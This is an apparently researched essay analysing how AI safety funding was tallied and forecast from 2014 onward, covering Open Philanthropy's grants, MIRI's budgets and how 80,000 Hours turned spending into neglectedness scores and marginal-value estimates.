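The harder problem in adding up AI safety funding is how much of the grant to include, since OpenAI could spend the money on any of its work. Farquhar had forecast $0.45 million for OpenAI's safety spending in 2017, less than a twentieth of one year's instalment. Including the whole instalment would almost double his forecast for the entire field, but excluding it would leave out any safety research the grant made possible and the influence Open Philanthropy sought.

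### How much did Open Philanthropy commit each year?

Open Philanthropy's annual reviews give rough totals for 2016 and 2017, but these do not match the award dates of its grants. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* counts about $11 million for AI risk in 2016, including $2.4 million for MILA and about $2 million for FHI, though both grants have award dates in 2017. The reviews count grants when Karnofsky and Tuna approve them, and completing the agreement and announcing the grant often took months.

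The same problem affects 2018 much more. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* reports that the foundation's biggest AI recommendation that year was five years of funding for a new Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The review doesn't give the amount or a total for AI, but Good Ventures lists the grant as $55 million, awarded in January 2019. The table shows the totals on both bases, in millions of dollars.

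| | By year of recommendation | By award date |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2016 | about 11 | about 6.6 |
| 2017 | about 40 | about 44 |
| 2018 | at least 56 | at least 1.3 |

The award-date figures count the MILA and FHI grants in 2017 instead of 2016. This is correct only if the 2017 review did not count those grants again, which is plausible because Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* lists only three grants for technical safety research, to MIRI, a Berkeley AI group and Percy Liang's laboratory at Stanford, and none to MILA. Combining the annual review's figure for 2016 with the award-date figure for 2017 would count about $4.4 million twice. The 2018 figures are minimums based on the Georgetown grant, the fellowships and a $100,000 grant to AI Impacts that Open Philanthropy lists for that year.

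Open Philanthropy's categories also differ from Farquhar's. In 2016 it counted about $1.4 million for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and SPARC, a summer programme that CFAR ran, as support for effective altruism, although Farquhar's tally included both through their FLI grants. Open Philanthropy also listed its general support for FLI, $100,000 in 2017 and $250,000 in 2018, under global catastrophic risks rather than AI.

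Open Philanthropy's AI funding rose from $11 million in 2016 to $40 million in 2017 entirely because of its grant to OpenAI. Without that grant, the 2017 total was about $10 million, slightly less than the year before. In 2016 AI received more of the senior staff's attention than any other cause, but less money than biosecurity (about $21 million), criminal justice reform ($20 million) and farm animal welfare ($15 million). This fits Karnofsky's explanation that staff time and a lack of ready projects limited the funding. A shortage of money would not explain it, because Open Philanthropy recommended over $100 million in grants across all its causes in 2016 and thought it could fairly easily have given more.

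### Other donors

FLI funded a second competition in 2018 with part of the money it had held back. The competition awarded about $2 million to ten projects on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. This round was less than a third as large as the first and focused on more advanced systems.

MIRI gained most from the rise in cryptocurrency prices in 2017. An anonymous Ethereum investor gave it about $1 million mid-year, and Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, gave about $760,000 in December. Each gift was larger than Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to MIRI, and neither donor needed foundation staff to investigate MIRI first.

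Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and of FLI, gave some of his money through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that began in 2017 and supported research groups working on threats to humanity. The charity made grants to other organisations, including MIRI, so Tallinn's gifts could be counted twice, like Musk's gift to FLI.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which the Centre for Effective Altruism set up in 2017, pooled donations from people who wanted someone else to choose the recipients. The fund was formally separate from Open Philanthropy, but its early choices relied on the judgement of Beckstead, who managed it while also investigating grants for Open Philanthropy. In 2018 the fund gave MIRI roughly half a million dollars.

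### Could the field have used more money?

Musk's gift made some smaller donors wonder whether they were still needed. Topher Hallquist wrote in explaining his 2015 donations that unfilled funding gaps had become harder to find and that there was a strong case for waiting to see what Musk's money achieved. In May 2016 Gaensbauer argued that the field still had plenty of room for more funding, and thought it could productively absorb between $10 million and $25 million in 2016. Farquhar put actual spending that year at $6.56 million.

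Some of Gaensbauer's evidence came from the organisations' own accounts of their needs. MIRI planned for a much larger budget, and FHI's assistant director said most of its income could be spent only on research, so its operations depended on private donations. Gaensbauer also claimed FLI could easily have awarded more than twice as much if it had received the money.

A reader objected to the claim about FLI, saying that FLI had $5 million to award and that Open Philanthropy added $1 million because it thought $6 million of the proposals deserved funding. The reader said Open Philanthropy would have added more if it had found more good proposals. The reader's figures are somewhat low, but the objection is strong, especially since FLI kept $4 million in reserve while it turned down more than 250 applicants, so a shortage of cash cannot explain all of those rejections.

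The size of the winning grants partly supports Gaensbauer, however. FLI had lowered the average grant to fund more projects, and many of the three-year projects had budgets of around $60,000 a year. Looking back in 2017, Open Philanthropy was surprised that they cost so little, because it would have expected a single graduate student to cost more. Some of the winning teams could probably have used larger grants, even if few of the rejected proposals deserved funding.

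Much of the disagreement is about who judges what counts as good use. MIRI's director, Nate Soares, told Open Philanthropy in 2016 that he would stop spending extra time on fundraising if MIRI had $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves. MIRI also wanted to spend a further $5 million on prizes for solving open problems. By its own account, MIRI could have used several million dollars more. Open Philanthropy had the money but gave $500,000 because it doubted the value of the research that a larger grant would buy. A total based on what organisations say they could spend is much higher than one based on what a careful donor would fund.

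Whether the field was short of money mattered for careers as well as donations. Gaensbauer pointed out that a talented computer scientist who believed money was the main shortage might take a well-paid job in industry and donate part of the salary, when the field needed their research more. If too many donors believed the field was fully funded, a small but important organisation might fail for lack of support.

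Gaensbauer thought worldwide funding was as likely as not to reach $100 million or more in 2017 or 2018. Open Philanthropy's commitments in 2017 were less than half that amount, even with OpenAI included. Its other AI commitments were about $10 million in each of 2016 and 2017, and the recipients had several years to spend much of that money. The largest donor in the field was therefore finding opportunities worth no more than the low end of Gaensbauer's range, although it might have found more with a larger staff.

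## How fast did yearly spending grow?

According to the 2017 tally, spending on AI safety grew by 87% in 2015 and 100% in 2016, and Farquhar's forecast implied 60% growth in 2017. The early totals are so small that modest corrections change these rates a good deal. For example, OpenAI existed for less than three weeks of 2015, and removing its $0.15 million for that year lowers 2015 growth to 79% and raises 2016 growth to 110%.

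The two-year increase is more reliable. Spending rose 3.7-fold between 2014 and 2016, or about 94% a year. If the 2014 figure is right and the 2016 total was between $5.2 million and $7.9 million, spending grew by an average of 72% to 112% a year.

### What drove the increase in 2016?

The table shows how much each part of the tally added to the total, in millions of dollars.

| | Change in 2016 | Change in 2017 (forecast) |
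|---|---|---|
| 32 smaller FLI grants | +1.75 | −0.25 |
| DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain | +0.90 | +0.50 |
| Strategic AI Research Centre | +0.37 | 0 |
| FHI, without that centre | −0.10 | +0.60 |
| MIRI | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| New centres at Berkeley, Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon | +0.10 | +1.40 |
| CFAR | +0.04 | +0.96 |
| FLI's own activities and the Yale group | +0.10 | +0.07 |
| **Sum of the lines** | **+3.26** | **+3.53** |

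The published totals rose by $3.28 million in 2016, which differs from the sum only because of rounding. The smaller FLI grants accounted for 53% of that increase, the three companies for 27% and the Strategic AI Research Centre for 11%. The centre's net contribution to strategy work was smaller than its own figure because FHI's other spending fell by $0.10 million that year. MIRI, the largest organisation in the field, increased its spending by only 6%.

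The doubling in 2016 owed much more to Elon Musk's gift than to Open Philanthropy. FLI's grants to the smaller projects, the strategy centre and CFAR account for $2.16 million of the increase. Open Philanthropy supplied about 17% of the money in that grant programme, so its share of the $2.16 million was roughly $0.37 million, and nearly all the rest was Musk's. Open Philanthropy's own grants to CHAI and MIRI can't have added more than about $0.15 million, because the two organisations' spending rose by only that much. By this estimate, Musk's money paid for about $1.8 million of the increase and Open Philanthropy's for about $0.5 million at most. Musk had promised the money in January 2015, so counting commitments instead of spending would put the jump in 2015.

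The date of the jump also depends on Farquhar's assumption that the smaller FLI projects spent nothing in 2015. If FLI's research teams spent a third of what they received that year, the field spent about $4.0 million in 2015, 129% more than in 2014. Spending would then have grown by 64% in 2016, or by 45% if the extra 2015 spending is subtracted from the 2016 total.

Counting DeepMind's three late 2016 hires for one month each lowers the 2016 total to $5.9 million and shifts growth from 2016 into 2017. With both corrections, spending would have grown by only 30% to 48% in 2016, making that year the slowest of the three instead of the fastest. Nobody knows exactly when the grantees spent their money or when DeepMind's researchers started, so the tally is good evidence that spending more than tripled in two years but poor evidence that it doubled in the second year.

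### How much of the growth forecast for 2017 was real?

The spreadsheet's lines for 2017 add up to $10.07 million, which implies growth of 54%. More than a quarter of the increase comes from the rationality-training group CFAR. For 2016, Farquhar entered only the $0.04 million from CFAR's FLI grant, but for 2017 he entered $1 million, his guess at its whole budget. CFAR had already spent $920,000 in 2015, as he noted in the version on AI Impacts, so nearly all of its apparent growth comes from counting a small part of its spending in 2016 and all of it in 2017.

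There are two consistent ways to treat CFAR. Leaving it out of both years gives $6.50 million for 2016 and $9.07 million for 2017, which is growth of 40%. Including its whole budget throughout, and assuming that it spent $920,000 in 2016 as well, gives the following totals:

- 2015: $3.28 million + $0.92 million = $4.20 million
- 2016: $6.50 million + $0.92 million = $7.42 million
- 2017: $10.07 million

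Without CFAR, yearly spending grew 77% in 2016 and 36% in 2017. Excluding it gives a better total for AI safety spending, because most of CFAR's work was teaching people to reason well.

The new centres at Berkeley, Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon, the most speculative part of the forecast, account for over half of the remaining increase. Without CFAR and these three centres, forecast spending rises from $6.40 million to $7.57 million, or 18%. The organisations that were already doing most of the work in 2016 were expecting fairly modest growth, and some of that growth would replace spending from the FLI grants, which Farquhar expected to start falling.

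Spending forecasts could change a lot within a year, even for an organisation that published its budgets. In April 2017 MIRI raised its spending forecast for the year to between $2.1 million and $2.5 million, with a best guess of $2.25 million. By its year-end fundraiser, MIRI (2017) expected to spend only about $1.9 million, because more researchers had left than it had planned for and its team had grown less than expected.

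MIRI spent just under $2.1 million in 2017, according to its later review, which was 21% more than its own figure of $1.73 million for 2016. The April forecast for 2017 would have implied growth of 30%, and the end-of-year forecast 10%. Each forecast was off by less than a tenth, but the resulting growth rates were off by about half.

MIRI's income grew far faster, reaching more than 2.5 times its 2016 level in 2017. About 42% of the 2017 contributions were in cryptocurrency, but even without those the total was 1.5 times the 2016 total.

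### From grants to yearly spending

Open Philanthropy's grants became so large in 2017 that the rule for dating them mattered more than any mistake in the tally. Three of them are enough to show the effect: the $30 million for OpenAI in March 2017, the $5.56 million for CHAI in August 2016, and the $3.75 million for MIRI in October 2017. One rule puts each grant entirely in the year of its award. Another spreads the money evenly over the months that the grant is meant to cover:

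amount for a year = grant × months of the term that fall in the year ÷ months in the whole term

If each grant is spread evenly over a term that starts the month after the award, nine of the 36 months of OpenAI's grant fall in 2017, which gives $30 million × 9/36 = $7.5 million. CHAI's 60-month grant covers all of 2017, which gives $5.56 million × 12/60 = $1.11 million. Two of the 36 months of MIRI's grant fall in 2017, which gives $3.75 million × 2/36 = $0.21 million. The table extends this calculation to later years and compares the results with the amounts counted by award date, in millions of dollars.

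| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 7.50 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 2.50 | 0 |
| CHAI | 0.37 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.74 |
| MIRI | 0 | 0.21 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.04 | 0 |
| **All three, spread evenly** | **0.37** | **8.82** | **12.36** | **12.36** | **4.65** | **0.74** |
| **All three, by award date** | **5.56** | **33.75** | **0** | **0** | **0** | **0** |

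Neither rule measures how much safety work anyone did. An even spread is a poor assumption about timing for a new centre such as CHAI, which had to recruit people before it could pay them. Farquhar expected CHAI to spend $0.50 million in 2017, less than half the even-spread figure.

Both rules also count money for OpenAI's other work, which Open Philanthropy said was mostly on advancing the state of the art in AI research. A third rule excludes the OpenAI grant and counts only the cost of the people working on safety, which Farquhar put at $0.45 million for one and a half researchers. OpenAI may have hired more safety researchers once it had the money, but even ten would have cost $3 million at that rate, less than a third of one yearly instalment of the grant.

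One can estimate the field's 2017 total under each rule by applying the rule to the three recipients and keeping Farquhar's forecast for everyone else, leaving out CFAR. Farquhar's $2 million for MIRI covers spending from all sources, including anything MIRI spent from the new grant that year, so spreading the grant evenly adds nothing to it. The award-date rule adds the whole $3.75 million but subtracts the $0.21 million already included in the $2 million, which gives $5.54 million for MIRI.

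| | By award date | Spread over the term | Cost of the safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 30.00 | 7.50 | 0.45 |
| CHAI | 0 | 1.11 | 0.50 |
| MIRI | 5.54 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Everyone else, without CFAR | 6.12 | 6.12 | 6.12 |
| **Total for 2017** | **41.66** | **16.73** | **9.07** |
| **Total for 2016 under the same rule** | **12.01** | **6.82** | **6.50** |
| **Growth in 2017** | **247%** | **145%** | **40%** |

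The largest total for 2017 is more than four times the smallest, although all three cover the same organisations. OpenAI accounts for almost all of the difference. Without it, the totals are $11.66 million, $9.23 million and $8.62 million. The first column would be somewhat higher if Open Philanthropy's other grants were also dated by when they were awarded, but those grants were much smaller.

Grouping grants by award date is the right way to study donors, because it shows when a foundation decided to give and how much it was willing to commit. Award dates also matter to someone deciding where to give next, because one year's spending does not show that CHAI and MIRI already had money for several more years. At the end of 2017, MIRI told supporters that, because of its larger reserves, it might be a better year than usual to consider giving to other projects.

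Spreading grants over their terms is a good way to estimate how much money organisations have to work with each year. The cost of the work is the right basis for measuring growth in safety research and for estimating the field's benefit per dollar spent. Using the award-date total instead would make each dollar appear less than a quarter as valuable, mainly because that larger total includes money for OpenAI's other research.

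Official accounts can also assign the same money to different years. A donor pledged $20 million to OpenAI in 2017 and paid it in 2018, according to *Schedule O*, a set of notes attached to OpenAI's tax return. OpenAI counted the pledge as income for 2017 in its financial statements but for 2018 in its tax return. A researcher who used the financial statements for 2017 and the tax return for 2018 would count the money twice, and one who did the reverse would miss it. The pledge was about twice Farquhar's forecast for the whole field.

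### Estimates for 2018 to 2020

No one repeated Farquhar's line-by-line count for 2018 or 2019. The best-known figure for 2019 is about $40 million, which 80,000 Hours estimated in early 2020 and reported in *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). That was about a tenth of the $416 million that the effective altruism movement gave to all causes in 2019, and about the same as the amount for biosecurity. The figure combines Open Philanthropy's average yearly grants for AI from 2017 to 2019 with a share of the money from other donors. To estimate that share, 80,000 Hours guessed that other donors gave a total of $30 million a year for work on the long-term future and on building the movement, then divided it among causes by impression. It called the results extremely rough.

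Averaging over three years was sensible because Open Philanthropy often made large grants lasting several years. But two grants probably made up most of the average: $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and $55 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University in January 2019. Together they add $28.3 million a year, or 71% of the $40 million average. Neither is a good measure of spending on safety research in 2019, because the first supported a whole AI laboratory and the second was five years of funding for a new centre.

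The same page gives a larger figure for AI, $83 million, which adds the estimated value of 430 people's work to the $40 million in spending. It values their work at $43 million by assuming $100,000 per person per year, though 80,000 Hours warned that this value could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The $83 million isn't a total of spending, because many of these people's salaries were already included in the $40 million.

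Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated in *The Precipice* that spending in 2020 was between $10 million and $50 million. Spending would have had to grow by an average of 11% a year from Farquhar's $6.56 million in 2016 to reach the bottom of that range, and by 66% a year to reach the top. Hilton, writing for 80,000 Hours, later estimated that around $50 million was spent in 2020 on reducing the worst risks from AI, which matches the top of Ord's range.

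Stephen McAleese built a longer series by adding up awards in the grant databases of Open Philanthropy and other large funders. He excluded Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund to avoid counting the same money twice. His yearly totals rose by an average of about $13 million a year, more than Farquhar had forecast the whole field would spend in 2017. They also fluctuated, which he attributed to large awards such as CHAI's 2021 grant of $11 million over five years.

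The rise from Farquhar's $10.5 million for 2017 to $40 million for 2019 mostly reflects a change of method. Treated as a single series, the two figures would give growth of 95% a year, as fast as in 2014 to 2016. But Farquhar counted spending, while the later figure is an average of commitments over a period that includes 2017, so it is as much an estimate for 2017 as for 2019.

A fairer comparison applies the three-year average to both years. By award date, Open Philanthropy's commitments to AI risk averaged about $17 million a year from 2015 to 2017. The average for 2017 to 2019 is at least $33 million, counting only the few known awards for 2018 and the Georgetown grant for 2019, so the average grew by at least 39% a year. Even this growth reflects two very large grants more than it reflects research. Open Philanthropy recommended roughly $40 million for AI in 2017, and Karnofsky reported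 that $6.5 million of it went to its three grants for technical safety research.

The figures also cover different sources of funding. Farquhar included companies' own spending on safety, which made up about a fifth of the line items in his forecast. The 80,000 Hours figure covers donations made as part of effective altruism, and McAleese's series covers grants from the major funds. McAleese separately estimated company spending at $32 million a year in the early 2020s, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Adding that to his grant totals would bring them closer to Farquhar's scope, but would combine one year of company costs with money promised elsewhere for several years.

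MIRI is one of the few organisations with comparable figures after 2017, and its spending accelerated. It planned to hire about ten more research staff over two years and forecast budgets of $2.8 million for 2018 and $3.5 million for 2019. It spent about $3.5 million in 2018, a year ahead of plan, and expected to spend between $5.5 million and $6 million in 2019. That is growth of about 65% in each year, and donations in 2017 largely made it possible. The rest of the field may not have grown as fast, because few other groups had received so much money so suddenly.

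Headcounts give a rough estimate of the whole field's spending in 2018, on a basis similar to Farquhar's. Dividing his 2016 total by the midpoint of the range of 30 to 45 researchers gives about $175,000 per researcher. Multiplying this by the 55 to 95 researchers in 2018 gives $10 million to $17 million, with a midpoint of about $13 million. That is twice the 2016 total, which implies growth of about 41% a year, close to the forecast for 2017 excluding CFAR. Another year at that growth rate would bring the 2019 total to about $18 million, less than half of the 80,000 Hours figure. The estimate doesn't include rising pay, which would increase it, particularly if a larger share of researchers worked at companies.

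Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building the field, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). That is about eight times its commitments to AI risk in 2017, or 25 times if the grant to OpenAI is left out.

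## How was the figure of ten million dollars a year used to value extra work?

80,000 Hours used $10 million a year as its measure of how neglected AI safety was. Combined with its other scores, this figure implied that one more person working on the problem would lower the risk of catastrophe by about 0.0003 percentage points. Using the tally's 2016 total of $6.56 million instead would raise the estimated benefit by half. Other choices matter far more. For example, dividing by the number of researchers the field will eventually have, instead of the number it had in 2016, can reduce the estimated value of a newcomer by a factor of twenty.

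### From an upper limit to a yearly figure

In April 2016, ten months before Farquhar published his tally, 80,000 Hours used $10 million only as an upper limit, writing that funding was "well under" that amount. Farquhar's 2015 total of $3.28 million easily fits that description, but his 2016 total fits it less well.

By 2017 the $10 million figure had changed from an upper limit to an estimate. The table of scores in Wiblin's profile lists "$10m of annual funding", but the text gives $9 million for 2017. That is in line with the tally's lower total, which leaves out most of CFAR's budget. The text's figure of $3 million for 2015 also matches the tally. The $10 million in the table could be a rounded version of either the lower total or the headline forecast.

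Later writers left out the caveats that AI Impacts had published with Farquhar's forecast. Wiblin wrote that spending "will come to" $9 million. In a later overview of AI safety funding, Stephen McAleese gave about $9 million as the tally's estimate for 2017, without mentioning that it was a forecast.

Wiblin's table gives no year for its $10 million, so readers could also mistake the forecast for actual spending in 2016, the last full year before the profile. Using $10 million would overstate the tally's figure for 2016 by 52%, and using the headline forecast would overstate it by 60%.

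Wiblin also used the $9 million figure to show how little the world spent on the problem. He wrote that people spent over 100 times as much trying to speed up AI, and 26,000 times as much on biomedical research. The biomedical ratio implies spending of about $234 billion. That is nearly 36,000 times the tally's 2016 total, so using the tally instead would support the same argument.

### How 80,000 Hours turned spending into a score

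80,000 Hours combines neglectedness with two other factors: scale, the good that solving the whole problem would do, and solvability, the fraction of the problem that doubling the direct effort would solve. Together they give:

value of one more person = scale × fraction solved by doubling ÷ people already working on it

The scores are logarithmic, so that users can add them instead of multiplying. For neglectedness, the published scale corresponds to this formula:

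score = 8 − 2 × log₁₀(yearly spending ÷ $10 million)

Wiblin's profile gave AI risk 15 for scale, 8 for neglectedness and 4 for solvability, a total of 27. On the framework's current scale, 15 for scale means that solving the problem would cut the risk of extinction by about 3.2 percentage points, the midpoint between 1 and 10 on a logarithmic scale. A solvability score of 4 means that doubling the effort would solve 1% of the problem. With 100 people already at work, as a neglectedness score of 8 implies, one more person averts

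3.2 percentage points × 0.01 ÷ 100 ≈ 0.0003 percentage points

or about one chance in 316,000. The framework's own table for converting total scores into benefits gives the same answer for a score of 27.

The next table shows how the result depends on spending, with the scores for scale and solvability unchanged.

| Yearly spending | What the figure is | Neglectedness score | Risk averted by another $1 million a year (percentage points) |
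|---|---|---|---|
| $1.75 million | Tally, 2014 | 9.5 | 0.018 |
| $6.56 million | Tally, 2016 | 8.4 | 0.0048 |
| $9.09 million | Lower forecast for 2017 | 8.1 | 0.0035 |
| $10 million | Wiblin's table | 8.0 | 0.0032 |
| $10.5 million | Headline forecast for 2017 | 8.0 | 0.0030 |
| $100 million | A tenfold error | 6.0 | 0.0003 |

The figures for 2016 and 2017 all lie within half a point of each other. A tenfold error would move the score by two points and cut the estimated value of each dollar by 90%. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem is more pressing than another when its total score is at least four points higher, and considers a gap of three or less a close call. A tenfold error could therefore turn a clear lead into a close call, but it could reverse the order of two problems only if their scores were within two points.

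AI risk led some causes by more than that. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, the 2016 scores made AI risk, the highest-rated of ten areas, over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, the lowest-rated. A thousandfold difference is six points, so AI risk would still have led by more than four points if its spending had been ten times higher than 80,000 Hours thought.

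If spending and staff numbers give different scores under the framework, the user takes the lower one. For 2016, a field of 30 to 45 researchers would score about 9, but the tally's spending gives 8.4, so the score is 8.4. 80,000 Hours also assumes that every problem receives at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise. Without a minimum, a problem with no spending would have an infinite score.

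The neglectedness score fell as the field grew. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, by 80,000 Hours, used later figures of $50 million for 2020 and about 300 people. These score 6.6 and 7.0 on the same scale, so neglectedness would be 6.6. If doubling the effort still solved the same fraction of the problem, each extra dollar would be worth a fifth as much as at $10 million.

### Why each doubling might be worth the same

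The method relies on an assumption about how quickly returns diminish. Critics of the framework have objected that the amount of existing effort does not show how steeply returns decline. They add that the method works poorly for problems where work brings little benefit until every part is finished. AI safety could be such a problem, since a technique that controls an AI system only most of the time might not prevent a catastrophe.

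In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) gives a reason to expect diminishing returns even when a partial solution is worth nothing. If nobody knows how hard a problem is, the amount of work it needs could plausibly span several orders of magnitude. If it is as likely to need between $10 million and $20 million as between $20 million and $40 million, or between $40 million and $80 million, each doubling of effort adds the same chance of success. The chance of success therefore rises linearly with the logarithm of total resources, x, and the value of one more unit is proportional to 1/x.

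*Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* says that 80,000 Hours drew on this work when it revised its framework, and credits Cotton-Barratt in particular. It also argues that increasing returns are more likely within an organisation than across a whole problem. The logarithmic rule describes ignorance about the problem more than the research itself. If people learned that the solution needed roughly $500 million of work, the first $100 million would add little chance of success and the last $100 million would add a lot. Cotton-Barratt recommends modelling the difficulty directly when people have a better idea of it.

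### The 2015 calculator

In 2015 Daniel Dewey and Owen Cotton-Barratt used this approach in an interactive calculator for people who were thinking of joining the field. They put it on the website of the Global Priorities Project, a research group to which Cotton-Barratt belonged. The user estimates three quantities:

- the total existential risk from developing highly capable AI, allowing for all the safety work that people will do
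- the share of the bad outcomes that doubling the safety research community would avert
- the size of the community by the time people develop the potentially dangerous systems

The value of one more researcher is roughly the risk multiplied by the share of it averted, divided by the size of the community. The calculator uses the community's future size, so the $10 million and the count of fewer than 100 people are useful only as starting points for a forecast.

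A reader complained that the calculator had replaced one impossible question with two others, about the total risk and the effect of doubling. Dewey agreed that both were hard, but he found it much easier to judge a reasonable range for them than for the original question. Cotton-Barratt's grant from the Future of Life Institute was partly meant to improve such estimates by asking experts and checking how well people had foreseen ways to deal with earlier problems.

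### One more researcher

Suppose that the risk is 10% and that doubling the field would avert a tenth of it, or one percentage point. If every doubling is worth the same, one more researcher in a field of N researchers averts

1 percentage point × log₂((N + 1) ÷ N)

For a field of 50, this is log₂(1.02) ≈ 0.029 percentage points, or about one chance in 3,500. For a field of 1,000, it is log₂(1.001) ≈ 0.0014 percentage points, or about one chance in 69,000. The table shows these marginal values alongside the average benefit per researcher, which counts every doubling since the field had one member.

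| Researchers in the field | Benefit of one more (percentage points) | Average benefit per researcher (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.029 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.014 | 0.066 |
| 300 | 0.0048 | 0.027 |
| 1,000 | 0.0014 | 0.010 |

The average value per researcher is four times the marginal value in a field of 50 and seven times in a field of 1,000, because early researchers account for most of the benefit. Dividing the whole field's expected achievement by the number of people in it therefore overstates what a newcomer would add. A career calculation on the EA Forum did this when it divided a 10% chance that the field would avert disaster by the expected number of researchers. A reader pointed out that 500 people would surely have much more than half the chance of 1,000, and the calculation's author added a correction for diminishing returns.

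80,000 Hours' method has a much smaller error in the opposite direction. It divides the benefit of doubling the field by the field's current size, which gives the average value of each person added in the doubling. The first person added is worth about 1.44 times that average.

The estimates of risk and solvability matter much more than this. In a field of 100, the worked example gives a newcomer 45 times the value implied by Wiblin's scores. A factor of 10 comes from assuming that doubling the field averts a tenth of the risk instead of a hundredth, and a factor of 3.2 comes from starting with a 10% risk instead of 3.2%. The remaining factor of 1.4 comes from the treatment of the first newcomer. The evidence for each of these inputs is much weaker than for the field's size in 2016.

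### The field's present size and its eventual size

AI safety had roughly 50 people in 2016 or 2017, but by McAleese's count it had passed 1,000 by 2025. A user of the calculator in 2017 who mistakenly entered the field's size at the time, instead of its future size, would have valued a career at least twenty times as highly as a user who correctly foresaw the growth.

Dividing by the eventual size can also be wrong, because it treats a researcher who joins early as no more useful than one who joins just before the dangerous systems arrive. One reader of the calculator made this objection, arguing that current work would be the most valuable per person and that adding people later cannot speed up some kinds of research. Dewey acknowledged that the calculator left out how early research influences the field's direction and how some work has to be done in sequence. One of the calculator's makers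 guessed that using the eventual size as a stand-in changed the answer by less than a factor of ten.

Early researchers may also attract others. Suppose a newcomer to a field of 50 makes it 2% larger, and it stays 2% larger as it grows, so that it eventually has 1,020 members instead of 1,000. The benefit is log₂(1.02) ≈ 0.029 percentage points, the same as the value of one more researcher in a field of 50. The present size is therefore the right number to divide by if growth depends entirely on work already done, and the eventual size is right if the newcomer has no effect on growth. The right number is probably somewhere in between, since several of the field's large increases came from donors' decisions that one extra researcher would hardly have affected.

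Cotton-Barratt's paper shows that this choice can reverse a conclusion. He compared work that would help if human-level AI arrived within 20 years with work that would help if it arrived in the following 50 years. He built two simple models, one in which present work had no effect on future work and one in which it made all future work proportionally larger. His inputs were median estimates from a few researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute.

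The researchers thought early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival. They also judged that people could tell what would help 1.5 times as well if arrival was early, and that an extra unit of work would count for ten times as much because less other work would be done in time. Multiplying these estimates gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, which makes work on early arrival about three times as valuable as work on late arrival. The growth model divides by the work people have already done, not by the total they will eventually do. Its estimate for early arrival is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on late arrival about one and a half times as valuable.

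Cotton-Barratt wrote that the two models deliberately erred in different directions and that the truth probably lay between them. Five researchers' estimates of the effect of less competing work ranged from 1.4 to 30, a more than twentyfold spread. The highest and lowest of the tally's figures for 2016 and 2017 differ by a factor of only 1.6.

### Spending in one year and over many years

In the logarithmic model, x is all the resources that people devote to the problem before they need a solution, but $10 million is only one year's spending. If a donor divides a one-time gift of $1 million by $10 million, the gift appears to increase the field's effort by 10%, which would avert 0.14 percentage points of risk in the worked example. If the field spends $10 million a year for 20 years, the gift adds only 0.5% to the total and averts 0.007 points. If spending starts at $10 million and grows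 by 20% a year, the 20-year total is about $1.87 billion and the gift averts 0.0008 points.

Using the figure for a single year overstates the value of the gift about 19-fold if spending stays constant and nearly 180-fold if it grows. The single-year figure would be correct for a donor who gave an extra $1 million every year to a field that spent $10 million every year. 80,000 Hours' scoring scale doesn't specify how long the doubled effort would last or how long the extra person would work, so users have to keep the two periods consistent.

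Cotton-Barratt's growth model depends on total past spending. The tally's figures for 2014 to 2016 add up to $11.6 million, so $10 million happens to be a passable estimate of what the field had spent by the start of 2017. It is somewhat too low, because MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had been working for years before 2014.

### Mainstream research in the divisor

Leaving academic research out of the total amount of work can double the estimated value of a dollar. Suppose that mainstream research on related subjects is worth as much as the $10 million of deliberate work, and that doubling all useful work, from $20 million to $40 million, would avert one percentage point of risk. Each added $1 million would then avert an average of 0.05 points. Someone who counts only the deliberate work but still assumes that doubling it would avert a full point will get 0.10 points per $1 million.

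80,000 Hours' remedy is to keep the narrow count and lower the solvability score. Doubling only the deliberate work raises the useful total from $20 million to $30 million, which averts log₂(1.5) ≈ 0.58 percentage points, or 0.058 per $1 million. This is close to the broad count's 0.05, so either definition works if the user applies it consistently. However, solvability scores are mostly judgement calls, and a reader of Wiblin's profile cannot tell how much he lowered his score of 4 to allow for academic work.

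### From researchers to dollars

The calculator valued a career, but donors needed the value of a dollar. The simplest conversion divides the benefit of one more researcher by the cost of employing that researcher:

risk averted per dollar = risk averted per researcher ÷ cost per researcher

According to the EA Forum's *Oxford Prioritisation Project*, a group of volunteer students at Oxford compared causes between January and May 2017. They estimated that a MIRI researcher's whole career would cost $1.8 million, with a likely range of $1 million to $3 million. In the worked example, $1 million would then avert about 0.016 percentage points of risk in a field of 50 and 0.0008 points in a field of 1,000.

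The $1.8 million seems low for a whole career. MIRI's 2016 budget came to $250,000 per researcher, so $1.8 million would pay for about seven years. Thirty years at that rate would cost $7.5 million before discounting later payments, and each dollar would look about a quarter as effective. 80,000 Hours' scale, which equates $10 million with 100 staff, implies only $100,000 per person per year.

In a 2018 survey, effective altruist organisations gave higher figures, valuing a junior employee's first three years at an average of $450,000 and a senior employee's at $3 million. But these figures measure how much the organisations thought their staff were worth to them, which can be far more than the cost of employing them.

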